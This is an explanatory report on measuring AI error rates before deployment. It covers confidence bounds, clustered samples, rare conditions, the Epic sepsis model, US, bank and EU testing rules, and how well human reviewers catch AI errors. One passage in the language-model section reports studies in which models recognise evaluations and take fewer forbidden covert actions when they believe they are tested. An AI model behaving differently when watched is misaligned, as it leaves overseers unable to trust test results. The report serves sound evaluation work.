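
Σ (from *k* = 0 to *x*) C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* cases went wrong. Free online calculators can solve this under the name "Clopper-Pearson", and should be set to a one-sided 95% bound. For 3 errors in 500 cases, the observed rate is 0.6% but the upper bound is about 1.5%, so the system fails a bar of 1%.

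The next table gives the number of cases needed to show that the true rate is below each bar. The last column is approximate.

| Errors in the test | Below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 7,750 |

PCAST accepts several other formulas, which give bounds between 1.9% and 3.2% for no errors in 100 cases. The deployer should name the formula before the test, because choosing the one with the lowest bound afterwards could turn a failure into a pass.

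The smallest test that could succeed is often a bad choice. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% meets a 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. A test of 2,000 cases can have up to 12 errors and still support "below 1%", and the same system would pass it about four times in five. A deployer who expects a few errors should run the larger test from the start.

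A deployer needs enough test cases to measure false positives and false negatives separately. To show that a face-matching program keeps both rates below 1%, the deployer needs at least 299 non-matching pairs and 299 matching pairs. This method becomes impractical at the very low failure rates that aviation requires.

### Clustered cases

The formulas assume that each case gives fresh information. Suppose a police force tests its program on 500 stills, 20 from each of 25 cameras. Stills from one camera share its angle and lighting, so if the program fails on one it will probably fail on others. Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation between 0, where results from the same camera are no more alike than any others, and 1, where they are always the same. With groups of size *m* and correlation *r*, the number of independent cases the test is worth is

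*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

For a correlation of 0.1, the 500 stills are worth 500 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 500 / 2.9, or about 172 independent cases. If the program made no errors, the upper bound is then about 1.7% rather than the 0.6% that 500 independent cases would give. Taking two stills from each of 250 cameras would be much better, because those 500 stills would be worth about 455 independent cases.

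The deployer can't estimate the correlation from a test without errors, so they must take it from an earlier test or assume a cautious value. In the worst case, each camera counts as only one test case, and 25 successes give an upper bound of 11% on the error rate.

Forensic studies have the same problem. Five of the 218 examiners in the Ames study made 20 of its 22 false matches. PCAST's bound of 2.2% treats every answer as independent, so it is probably too low. To and Cuellar note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (2026) that the 14,224 answers in the newer fingerprint study concern crime-scene-style prints from only 23 people. A study with many answers can therefore cover little of the variety in real cases.

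### Rare conditions

Suppose a program detects a disease that 2% of patients have. It has a *sensitivity* of 95%, meaning it finds 95% of the patients who are ill, and a *specificity* of 95%, meaning it clears 95% of those who are healthy. Of 10,000 patients, 200 are ill and the program finds 190 of them. It also raises a false alarm for 490 of the 9,800 healthy patients. Only 190 of its 680 alarms, or 28%, are right.

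The developer may have tested the program on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, which is a sensible way to measure sensitivity and specificity with few cases. In that test, 95% of the alarms would have been right. In a clinic where few patients are ill, a much smaller share will be right, even though the program works exactly as well as it did in the test. The deployer should recalculate this figure using the proportion of the receiving institution's patients who are ill.

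A test also needs more cases when positives are rare. If a hospital tests the program on ordinary patients, it needs about 15,000 of them to include 299 who are ill. The drug company in the earlier example received 500 serious side-effect reports among 10,000, and its model missed 10 of them. Only those 500 reports show how often the model misses a serious one, so the upper bound on its miss rate is about 3.4%. To test for missed cases without reviewing so many ordinary ones, a deployer can add positive cases from old records, as long as they include difficult ones.

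### Choosing the bar after seeing the results

The institution should have a dated record, made before the test, of the maximum acceptable error rate, the number of cases, the definition of an error and the rule for declined answers. Without one, a deployer who finds 6 errors in 300 cases can calculate an upper bound of about 3.9% and then announce that the limit was 4%. The calculation would be correct, but the test could not have failed because the deployer chose the limit after seeing the result.

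Dropping errors afterwards does the same damage. The Miami-Dade fingerprint study reported that 35 of its 42 false matches were probably clerical errors. Without them, the rate falls from 4.2% to 0.7%. PCAST gave both figures but considered the exclusion inappropriate. Clerical errors also happen in real casework, where they can lead to a wrongful conviction just as easily.

Running many tests and reporting only the best is harder to detect. A system with a true error rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of getting 150 cases in a row right, which would support a claim of "below 2%". If the deployer tries 20 versions of a language model's instructions, each with that same error rate and each on 150 new cases, there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The deployer can try 20 versions, but should then test the winner once on cases that played no part in choosing it, and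 report that result.

### Comparison with human performance

Sometimes the institution cares less about whether the system meets a fixed standard than about whether it is as good as the people who do the work now. The system and the people should then judge the same cases. The people tested should be typical of those who do the job, and they should have their usual time and information.

Even a fairly measured human average can mislead, because a few people may make most of the errors. The firearms examiners in the Ames study had a false positive rate of 1.5%, but the rate was about 0.14% without the five worst. An AI system with a rate of 1.4% would beat the average and still make false matches about ten times as often as the other examiners. The deployer should show how the system compares with the median person as well as the average.

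A small test that finds "no significant difference" does not show that the system is as good as people. Suppose people make 2 errors in 50 cases and the system makes 5 in another 50. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results are also compatible with the system having an error rate 14 percentage points higher.

A *non-inferiority* test deals with this by requiring the deployer to show that the system is not worse than people by more than a set *margin*. The institution chooses the margin before the test, as the largest difference it will accept. The system passes if the upper confidence bound on the difference is below the margin. Suppose people and the system each judge 1,000 different cases, both make errors in 4% of them, and the margin is one percentage point. The observed difference is zero, but its upper bound is about 1.4 points, so the system fails. With about 2,100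 cases for each, the same error rates would pass. If both true error rates are 4%, the deployer should plan for about 4,750 cases for each to have an 80% chance of passing. Fewer cases are needed when people and the system judge the same ones.

The Swedish MASAI trial, whose main result appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, used this method on a large scale. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, the usual practice, or with AI support, which left most scans to a single radiologist. The researchers counted cancers that appeared between screenings, many of which a better reading might have caught. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18, just below the margin of 1.20. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported reading is not much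 worse than the usual practice, but it was too small to establish that AI-supported reading is better.

The margin should depend on the harm from extra errors and on what the institution gains in return. A hospital with too few radiologists may reasonably accept slightly more missed cancers if every patient gets a result a month earlier. Any margin is hard to justify if the system offers only a small saving. The institution should also compare each replacement system with the original human standard. Otherwise several small losses could add up, as they can when each new medical device is cleared by comparison with an earlier one.

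### Language models

A language model can give different answers to the same question, even on the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that one model, asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times on that setting, produced 80 different texts. This can happen because the number of other requests a server is handling can change how it rounds numbers. Most such differences are harmless, but a deployer can't assume that a model that got a case right once will get it right again.

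The deployer should run each test case several times with the settings it will use in practice. Ten runs of 100 questions are a clustered sample, not 1,000 independent cases, but they can reveal differences between systems that a single run would miss. One model might get each question wrong in one run out of ten, while another might always get the same ten questions wrong. Both have an error rate of 10%, but taking the most common answer across runs would remove most of the first model's errors and none of the second's.

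Models may also have seen the test questions in training. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions. Testers can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. When Hugh Zhang and colleagues did so for a well-known arithmetic test in 2024, some models scored up to 8% lower on the new questions, while the strongest models' scores hardly dropped. A deployer can reduce this risk by testing with its own confidential cases from after the model's training ended. It should keep those cases out of any service that may train on what users enter.

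It takes people a long time to mark thousands of written answers, so testers often use another model as the grader. The grader's mistakes distort the result. If a model gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000 and the grader misses 20 of them, the measured error rate will be 3% when the true rate is 5%. The grader may also make the same mistakes as the model it is grading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong on a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of tests.

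People should therefore check a random sample of the answers that the grader accepted. If they check 299 and find none wrong, the deployer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. They should also check the rejected answers, because a strict grader can make a good system look bad.

Finally, a model, like a person, may behave differently if it recognises a test. The Houston Forensic Science Center slips mock evidence into its firearms examiners' ordinary work and offers a gift card to anyone who spots it. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports that examiners who recognised a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive", according to a 2025 analysis. This would make error rates look better in studies where examiners know they are being tested than in casework. The evidence is thin, since it comes from 11 examiners in one laboratory,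 and by March 2026 the journal that published the analysis was investigating concerns about it.

The evidence about language models is stronger. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models took fewer forbidden covert actions when they believed they were being tested.

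This matters most when the deployer wants to know how a model will behave, for example whether an agent with access to patient records will stay within its permissions. It matters less for a model that only sorts side-effect reports, which is unlikely to do the job differently in a test. In both cases the best precaution is to mix test cases into the ordinary flow of work, as Houston does, with the same format, typing errors and missing fields, and compare the results with those of the open test. If the model does noticeably worse on the hidden cases, the institution should use the error rate from those cases.

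## Showing that the system works in the deployer's own setting

A developer's test measures how a system performs on the developer's cases. A deployer has different cases, and often different equipment, records and staff, so it needs its own evidence before it can claim the developer's error rate.

ADLM, a society for laboratory medicine, warns that a model developed in one institution may not perform similarly in another, and that changes in patients, clinical practice, laboratory methods or disease prevalence can affect a model over time. Differences in record-keeping are easier to overlook. If nurses at the hospital where the model was tested entered blood pressures within minutes, and nurses at the new hospital enter them at the end of a shift, the model will use readings that are hours old.

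With a language model, the deployer's prompt matters too. If a developer tested the prompt "list every drug in this record", that test is poor evidence for a hospital that asks for a one-paragraph summary, which may leave out a drug.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body damages its own organs in response to an infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

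Epic reported an *AUC* (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the hospital had chosen, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

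Part of the gap probably came from Epic's methods rather than anything unusual about Michigan. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises at that moment looks accurate but comes too late to help. A local test can expose this kind of mistake as well as a mismatch between hospitals. Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version.

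Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past records. In Epic's own tests, its AUC was 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had each fine-tuned it. To compare the four, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
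|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's figures held up much better this time, and the new version beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But a hospital could not have set up its alerts using Epic's figures alone. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis cases.

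The AUC is also a poor guide to false alarms. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a larger share of alarms were false there than at Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. Staff may see several alerts for one patient. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, a hospital had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours.

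The last row of the table concerns patients for whom the model had no reliable score. During a patient's first hour in hospital, the model needs a blood count to produce a reliable score, so the researchers left out anyone who developed sepsis in that hour without one. If these patients count as misses, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. A warning would have had little time to help these patients, but a hospital that is slow to take blood should know that the model covers fewer of its patients.

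According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Hospitals that skip the fine-tuning cannot rely on the four-site results either, because none of the four systems tested the model without it.

### Running a local test

A hospital considering a sepsis model like Epic's should start with every adult patient from a recent period, including those with incomplete records, because people who pick cases by hand tend to pick the clear ones. The hospital needs about 370 patients with sepsis to estimate a detection rate of about 60% to within five percentage points. That means about 11,000 patients in total at the average sepsis rate in the four-site study.

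Next, the hospital needs correct answers that do not depend on the model. There are too many records to read all 11,000, so two doctors who have not seen the scores can review a sample, with a third to settle disagreements. The sample must include patients the model did not flag.

The hospital then has to scale up the results to all its patients. Suppose the model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients. The doctors review 200 of the flagged patients and find sepsis in 50, which suggests 250 cases among all 1,000. They also review 600 of the 9,000 other patients and find 6 cases, which suggests 90 in total. The model caught about 250 of 340 cases, or 74%. Dividing the 50 by all 56 cases the doctors found would give 89%, which is too high because they reviewed a fifth of the flagged patients but only a fifteenth of the others. The true number of missed cases could plausibly be from 33 to 195, so the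 doctors should review more of the patients the model did not flag.

Using diagnoses already in the records would take less work but be riskier. Wong's team identified sepsis automatically, partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, so a patient whose infection nobody treated could not count as a missed case. Doctors were also receiving the alerts, which may have prompted them to place the orders that made an alert count as correct. The rate of sepsis did not change after the new model came into use, which suggests this effect was small.

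A *silent trial*, which the FDA calls shadow deployment, avoids the problem because the staff treating the patients do not see the model's output. Since the model runs on live data, the trial can also reveal faults that a test on old records would miss, such as a laboratory result that reaches the model three hours late. The hospital should decide beforehand what to do if the model's output appears to identify a patient in danger whom the staff have missed.

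The best time for a silent trial is before anyone relies on the system. The researchers in the four-site study would have preferred to run both versions of Epic's model silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

The trial should also record when staff recognised the problem without the model, because an alert is useful only if it comes before then. Among the sepsis cases that Epic's second version caught, its alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians recognised sepsis, depending on the site. The study did not measure whether the earlier warning saved lives. A silent trial cannot show this either, or how staff will respond to the alerts, because nobody acts on them.

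The hospital should then compare results by age, sex, ethnicity and ward. Wong and colleagues found no group for which the model was clearly worse once they accounted for how common sepsis was in that group. But even their large study had few cases in some groups, and only 32 of the Michigan patients with sepsis were Asian. If the model caught 60% of the cases in a group that small, the true rate could be between about 43% and 77%.

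Finally, the hospital compares the results with the acceptance threshold it set beforehand, using the confidence bound and not just the observed rate. If the model works in the emergency department but not on the wards, the hospital can confirm the result on new patients and then limit the model to the emergency department.

A police force can test a face-matching program in much the same way, using stills from its own closed cases in which evidence other than a face match established who the person was. It should add stills of volunteers whose photographs are not in the database, and count how often the program returns the wrong person.

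### Cost and options for small deployers

In the example above, two doctors each review 800 records. At 15 minutes per record, they need 400 hours in total, which would cost $60,000 at $150 an hour. Connecting the model to live data would add to that cost. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), said that one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which he did not name, spends millions of dollars a year overseeing a handful of models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

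Many hospitals do not run a local test. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to have done so. These figures are self-reported and do not show how thorough the tests were. A hospital's AI committee can only arrange tests of tools it knows about, and a separate 2025 survey cited in *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* found that 84% of US health systems had an AI committee but only 10% had an automated inventory of their AI tools.

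In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), CHAI's leaders called for independent laboratories to evaluate health AI for hospitals that could not test it themselves. CHAI planned about 30 across the country. It dropped the idea in early 2025, before its members had settled who would pay or how under-resourced hospitals would get the results. Anderson now calls the plan a misstep, because doctors and nurses turned out to be more interested in monitoring AI tools after buying them. In October 2025 two senior federal health officials wrote that the government would not make taxpayers fund such laboratories.

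Smaller testing laboratories survive. Two medical schools supply patient records, with the names removed, to BeeKeeper AI, a company that runs vendors' heart failure models on them in a secure system. The American Heart Association is working on a similar laboratory for models that predict heart disease, according to Fierce Healthcare. *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) reports that states are also setting up sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision. Anderson told Hughes that the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that the tools work.

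A shared test set saves a small hospital the most expensive part of testing a model, establishing the correct answers. It does not show whether the hospital's own blood results reach the model on time. An expert quoted in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade* calls local validation "nonnegotiable" and cites the Epic model as the reason. For a small hospital, local validation may have to be a short silent trial that checks the data feed and the number of alerts, in addition to evidence from elsewhere.

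Hospitals can also pool results. The four health systems in the Epic study each ran the same analysis on their own patients and shared the results but no patient records. Ten rural hospitals with 40 sepsis cases each could do the same and together have enough cases for a useful estimate. But the average could hide one hospital where the model does badly. If the model detects 60% of a single hospital's 40 cases, its true detection rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%, so the hospital would notice only a large difference from the others.

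### Federal agencies under M-25-21

Memorandum M-25-21 already requires US federal agencies to test some of the AI they use. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for *high-impact* AI. The definition, quoted in Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety.

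Before using such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. According to the National Law Review, the assessment covers the system's intended purpose, expected benefit and performance, and the agency must keep it up to date while the system is in use. The agency must also train staff, provide human oversight and offer people a remedy or an appeal. If the agency cannot see the vendor's model or data, the memorandum allows it to query the system and observe the answers, in effect a black-box study.

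An agency must stop or pause a high-impact use that does not comply. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report waivers to OMB and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. NASA, the Labor Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs were among those that had met the requirements. Others had unfinished work or had reclassified some of their uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

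Reclassifying a use can be legitimate, but it is also the easiest way to comply, since these rules require no test once a use is no longer classed as high-impact. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). This is reasonable if a person assesses every applicant. If a recruiter reads only the applications that the AI ranks highest, the AI's output is the principal basis for rejecting the rest. The agency should have to show from its records whether a person assesses every applicant or only those the AI ranks highest.

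Agencies list their AI uses in an annual inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells them to include a use when in doubt, and OMB checks the entries against a set of required fields. This check can catch missing answers but is unlikely to reveal that a test was badly designed.

### Banks and vendor models

US banks have had guidance on testing their models since long before the current wave of AI. The best-known version, SR 11-7 from 2011, asked banks to validate the models they bought as well as those they built, and to use validators independent of the developers. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it in April 2026. The new guidance also replaces a 1997 document on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

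The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main ideas of the earlier guidance. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need prevents this, they should limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. Validation includes *outcomes analysis*, which compares the model's predictions with what later happened, such as which borrowers defaulted. The guidance also keeps *effective challenge*, a critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed.

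A vendor may refuse to give a bank its code, data or method. The guidance accepts this but still applies the same principles. The bank should learn what it can about the model's design and development data, have its own staff or outsiders validate the model, and keep comparing the model's output with real outcomes. If the vendor customises the model, the bank should document and justify the changes. A hospital could take almost the same approach to Epic's model.

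The new guidance is weaker in other respects. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, leaving each bank to decide on suitable controls. So it covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that answers customers' questions about loans, even though the chatbot is harder to test. It also defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial consequences, so banks may give less attention to harm to people the model wrongly rejects.

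### Deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most of the duty to test on the *provider*, its term for the developer or the company that sells the system under its own name. Deployers of high-risk systems, such as systems that rank job applicants, must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. They must suspend use if they have reason to believe the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

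Public bodies and some companies, including those that score people's credit, must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it and notify a national authority of the results. The assessment covers who could be harmed and how, but the Act does not explicitly require the deployer to measure accuracy on its own cases. A deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including the duties on accuracy.

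The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A deployer should check the amended text for the date that applies to its system.

| | Evidence before use | Who checks it |
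|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | A test and an impact assessment for high-impact AI | The agency itself; OMB reviews the inventory and receives reports of waivers |
| US bank guidance | Validation, including of vendor models | The bank's own staff or outside experts it chooses |
| EU AI Act | An assessment of effects on fundamental rights, from some deployers | The deployer, which notifies a national authority |

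Of the three documents, M-25-21 calls for the most useful evidence, and the bank guidance explains most clearly who should review it. None of them requires the deployer to have an outsider approve its test results before using the system. A court or other receiving institution should therefore ask for the results rather than accept a statement that the deployer has complied.

### Models that hospitals build for themselves

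Some academic medical centres (hospitals attached to medical schools) build AI models and use them on their own patients. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress should create a separate framework for these models instead of regulating them as commercial medical devices or leaving them unregulated. Three experts supported the plan, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

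The present rules can treat similar models differently. UC San Diego Health's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* objects that researchers may face more scrutiny than vendors of electronic records whose models do the same job. Gottlieb has business interests in this area. In 2025 MedTech Dive described him as a venture capital partner and a board member of Tempus AI, which sells medical AI products. But a special route for hospitals' own models would not obviously benefit such companies.

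The strongest reason to treat in-house models separately is that the developer and the deployer are the same organisation. The hospital can train and test the model on the patients it will treat, and its engineers can talk to the doctors who use it. But nobody outside the hospital has a reason to look for errors, and the researchers who built the model may want to publish a success. A framework should therefore require a silent trial and have people from outside the project judge the results.

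Hospital laboratories already work under rules like this. Before a US laboratory uses an FDA-cleared blood test on patients, it must show that it can match the manufacturer's accuracy and precision, and check that the normal range suits its own patients. A laboratory that develops its own test must establish the performance figures itself. Inspectors usually visit every two years. A federal court ruled in March 2025 that the FDA cannot regulate laboratory-developed tests as medical devices, so these rules are now the main federal check on those tests.

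Applying the same approach to AI would require a clear limit on where the hospital may use the model and inspectors who can judge a validation study. If a second hospital wants to use the model, the first hospital's results have the same standing as a developer's, so the second hospital needs its own test.

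## How much a human reviewer adds to the showing

Deployers with weak test results often answer that a person checks every output before anyone relies on it, and some institutions accept this. Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule that requires anyone who uses AI to prepare a court filing to "carefully review" it. Their signature certifies that they did. Williams (2026) found in *From Process to Evidence* that the New York courts' rules and guidance on AI treat careful review as sufficient protection. Nobody has measured how often reviewers of AI-written legal documents catch the errors.

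### Errors that remain after review

Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong and *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects. The share of outputs that are still wrong after review is

***e*(1 − *d*)**.

If 2% of outputs are wrong before review and the reviewer catches 90% of the errors, 0.2% of outputs are still wrong. If the reviewer catches 40%, 1.2% are still wrong.

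Reviewers also replace correct outputs with wrong ones. If they do this to a share *w* of the correct outputs, the total becomes

***e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w***.

Suppose *w* is 1%. The reviewer who catches 90% of errors now leaves about 1.2% of outputs wrong, and the one who catches 40% leaves about 2.2% wrong, more than the 2% that would be wrong with no reviewer. When a system is accurate, it is especially easy for a reviewer to add more errors than they remove, because at a 2% error rate they see 49 correct outputs for every wrong one.

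Deployers often assume a value for *d*. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on US food-assistance payments, assumes that reviewers fix 80% of the real errors that the AI flags. Checking only the flagged cases brings 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate if reviewers fix all of those errors, but 17 if they fix 60%.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to work out both *d* and *w*. Each of 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their own answer. The doctors were right 70.8% of the time before they saw CORA's answers and 82.6% afterwards.

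CORA itself was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors ended with the correct answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, so *d* was 34%. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, so *w* was about 10%. Of the final answers, 17.4% were wrong, compared with 12.5% if the doctors had accepted every answer from CORA. The study is good evidence that CORA helps doctors, but a deployer could not use it to argue that doctors make CORA's answers safer. With a real patient, the doctors might have caught more errors, since they could have examined the skin and asked questions.

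### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If they did as well as the other group on the three unaltered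 cases, they were right on only about 62% of the altered ones. The errors misled doctors despite their training, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether the training helped.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

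In a test closer to everyday office work, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to fix the errors adequately, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The catch rate was therefore only about 25% to 35%. If reviewers caught 30% of errors, a system with a 2% error rate would still be wrong 1.4% of the time after review.

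Deployers sometimes add citations to help reviewers check an answer, but the citations can also mislead. In 48 cases in the CORA study, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of CORA's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did.

Williams points out that a document doesn't show what is missing from it, so a lawyer can find an omitted precedent only by redoing the research. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects published figures on how many omissions people catch. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of the words missing from text. Omissions are not always harder to catch than other errors, since the doctors in Biro's study caught both at about the same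 low rate.

### When people and AI do better together

A person with AI usually does better than the same person without it, but often no better than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

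*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when people alone were more accurate than the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can tell when the AI is wrong.

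The reviewer and the AI also need to make different mistakes. In the CORA study, the doctor's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong in 44 of the 736 decisions. Someone who always knew which answer to trust would have been wrong 6% of the time, but the doctors' final answers were wrong far more often.

Review also works better when errors are easy to check. According to *For the record*, a review of speech technology in health care, human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who dictated a note knows what it should contain. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed the error, and the least experienced left it in. People defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify,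 according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A deployer therefore cannot use the rate at which reviewers catch errors in dictated notes to support a claim about how well they catch errors in diagnoses.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers may catch fewer errors after years of relying on a system. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, and it is mixed. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland working without AI. The rate at which these doctors found precancerous adenomas fell from 28.4% before their clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The study was observational, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned that other factors might have influenced the result (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

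*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the polyp detector GI Genius. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
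| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

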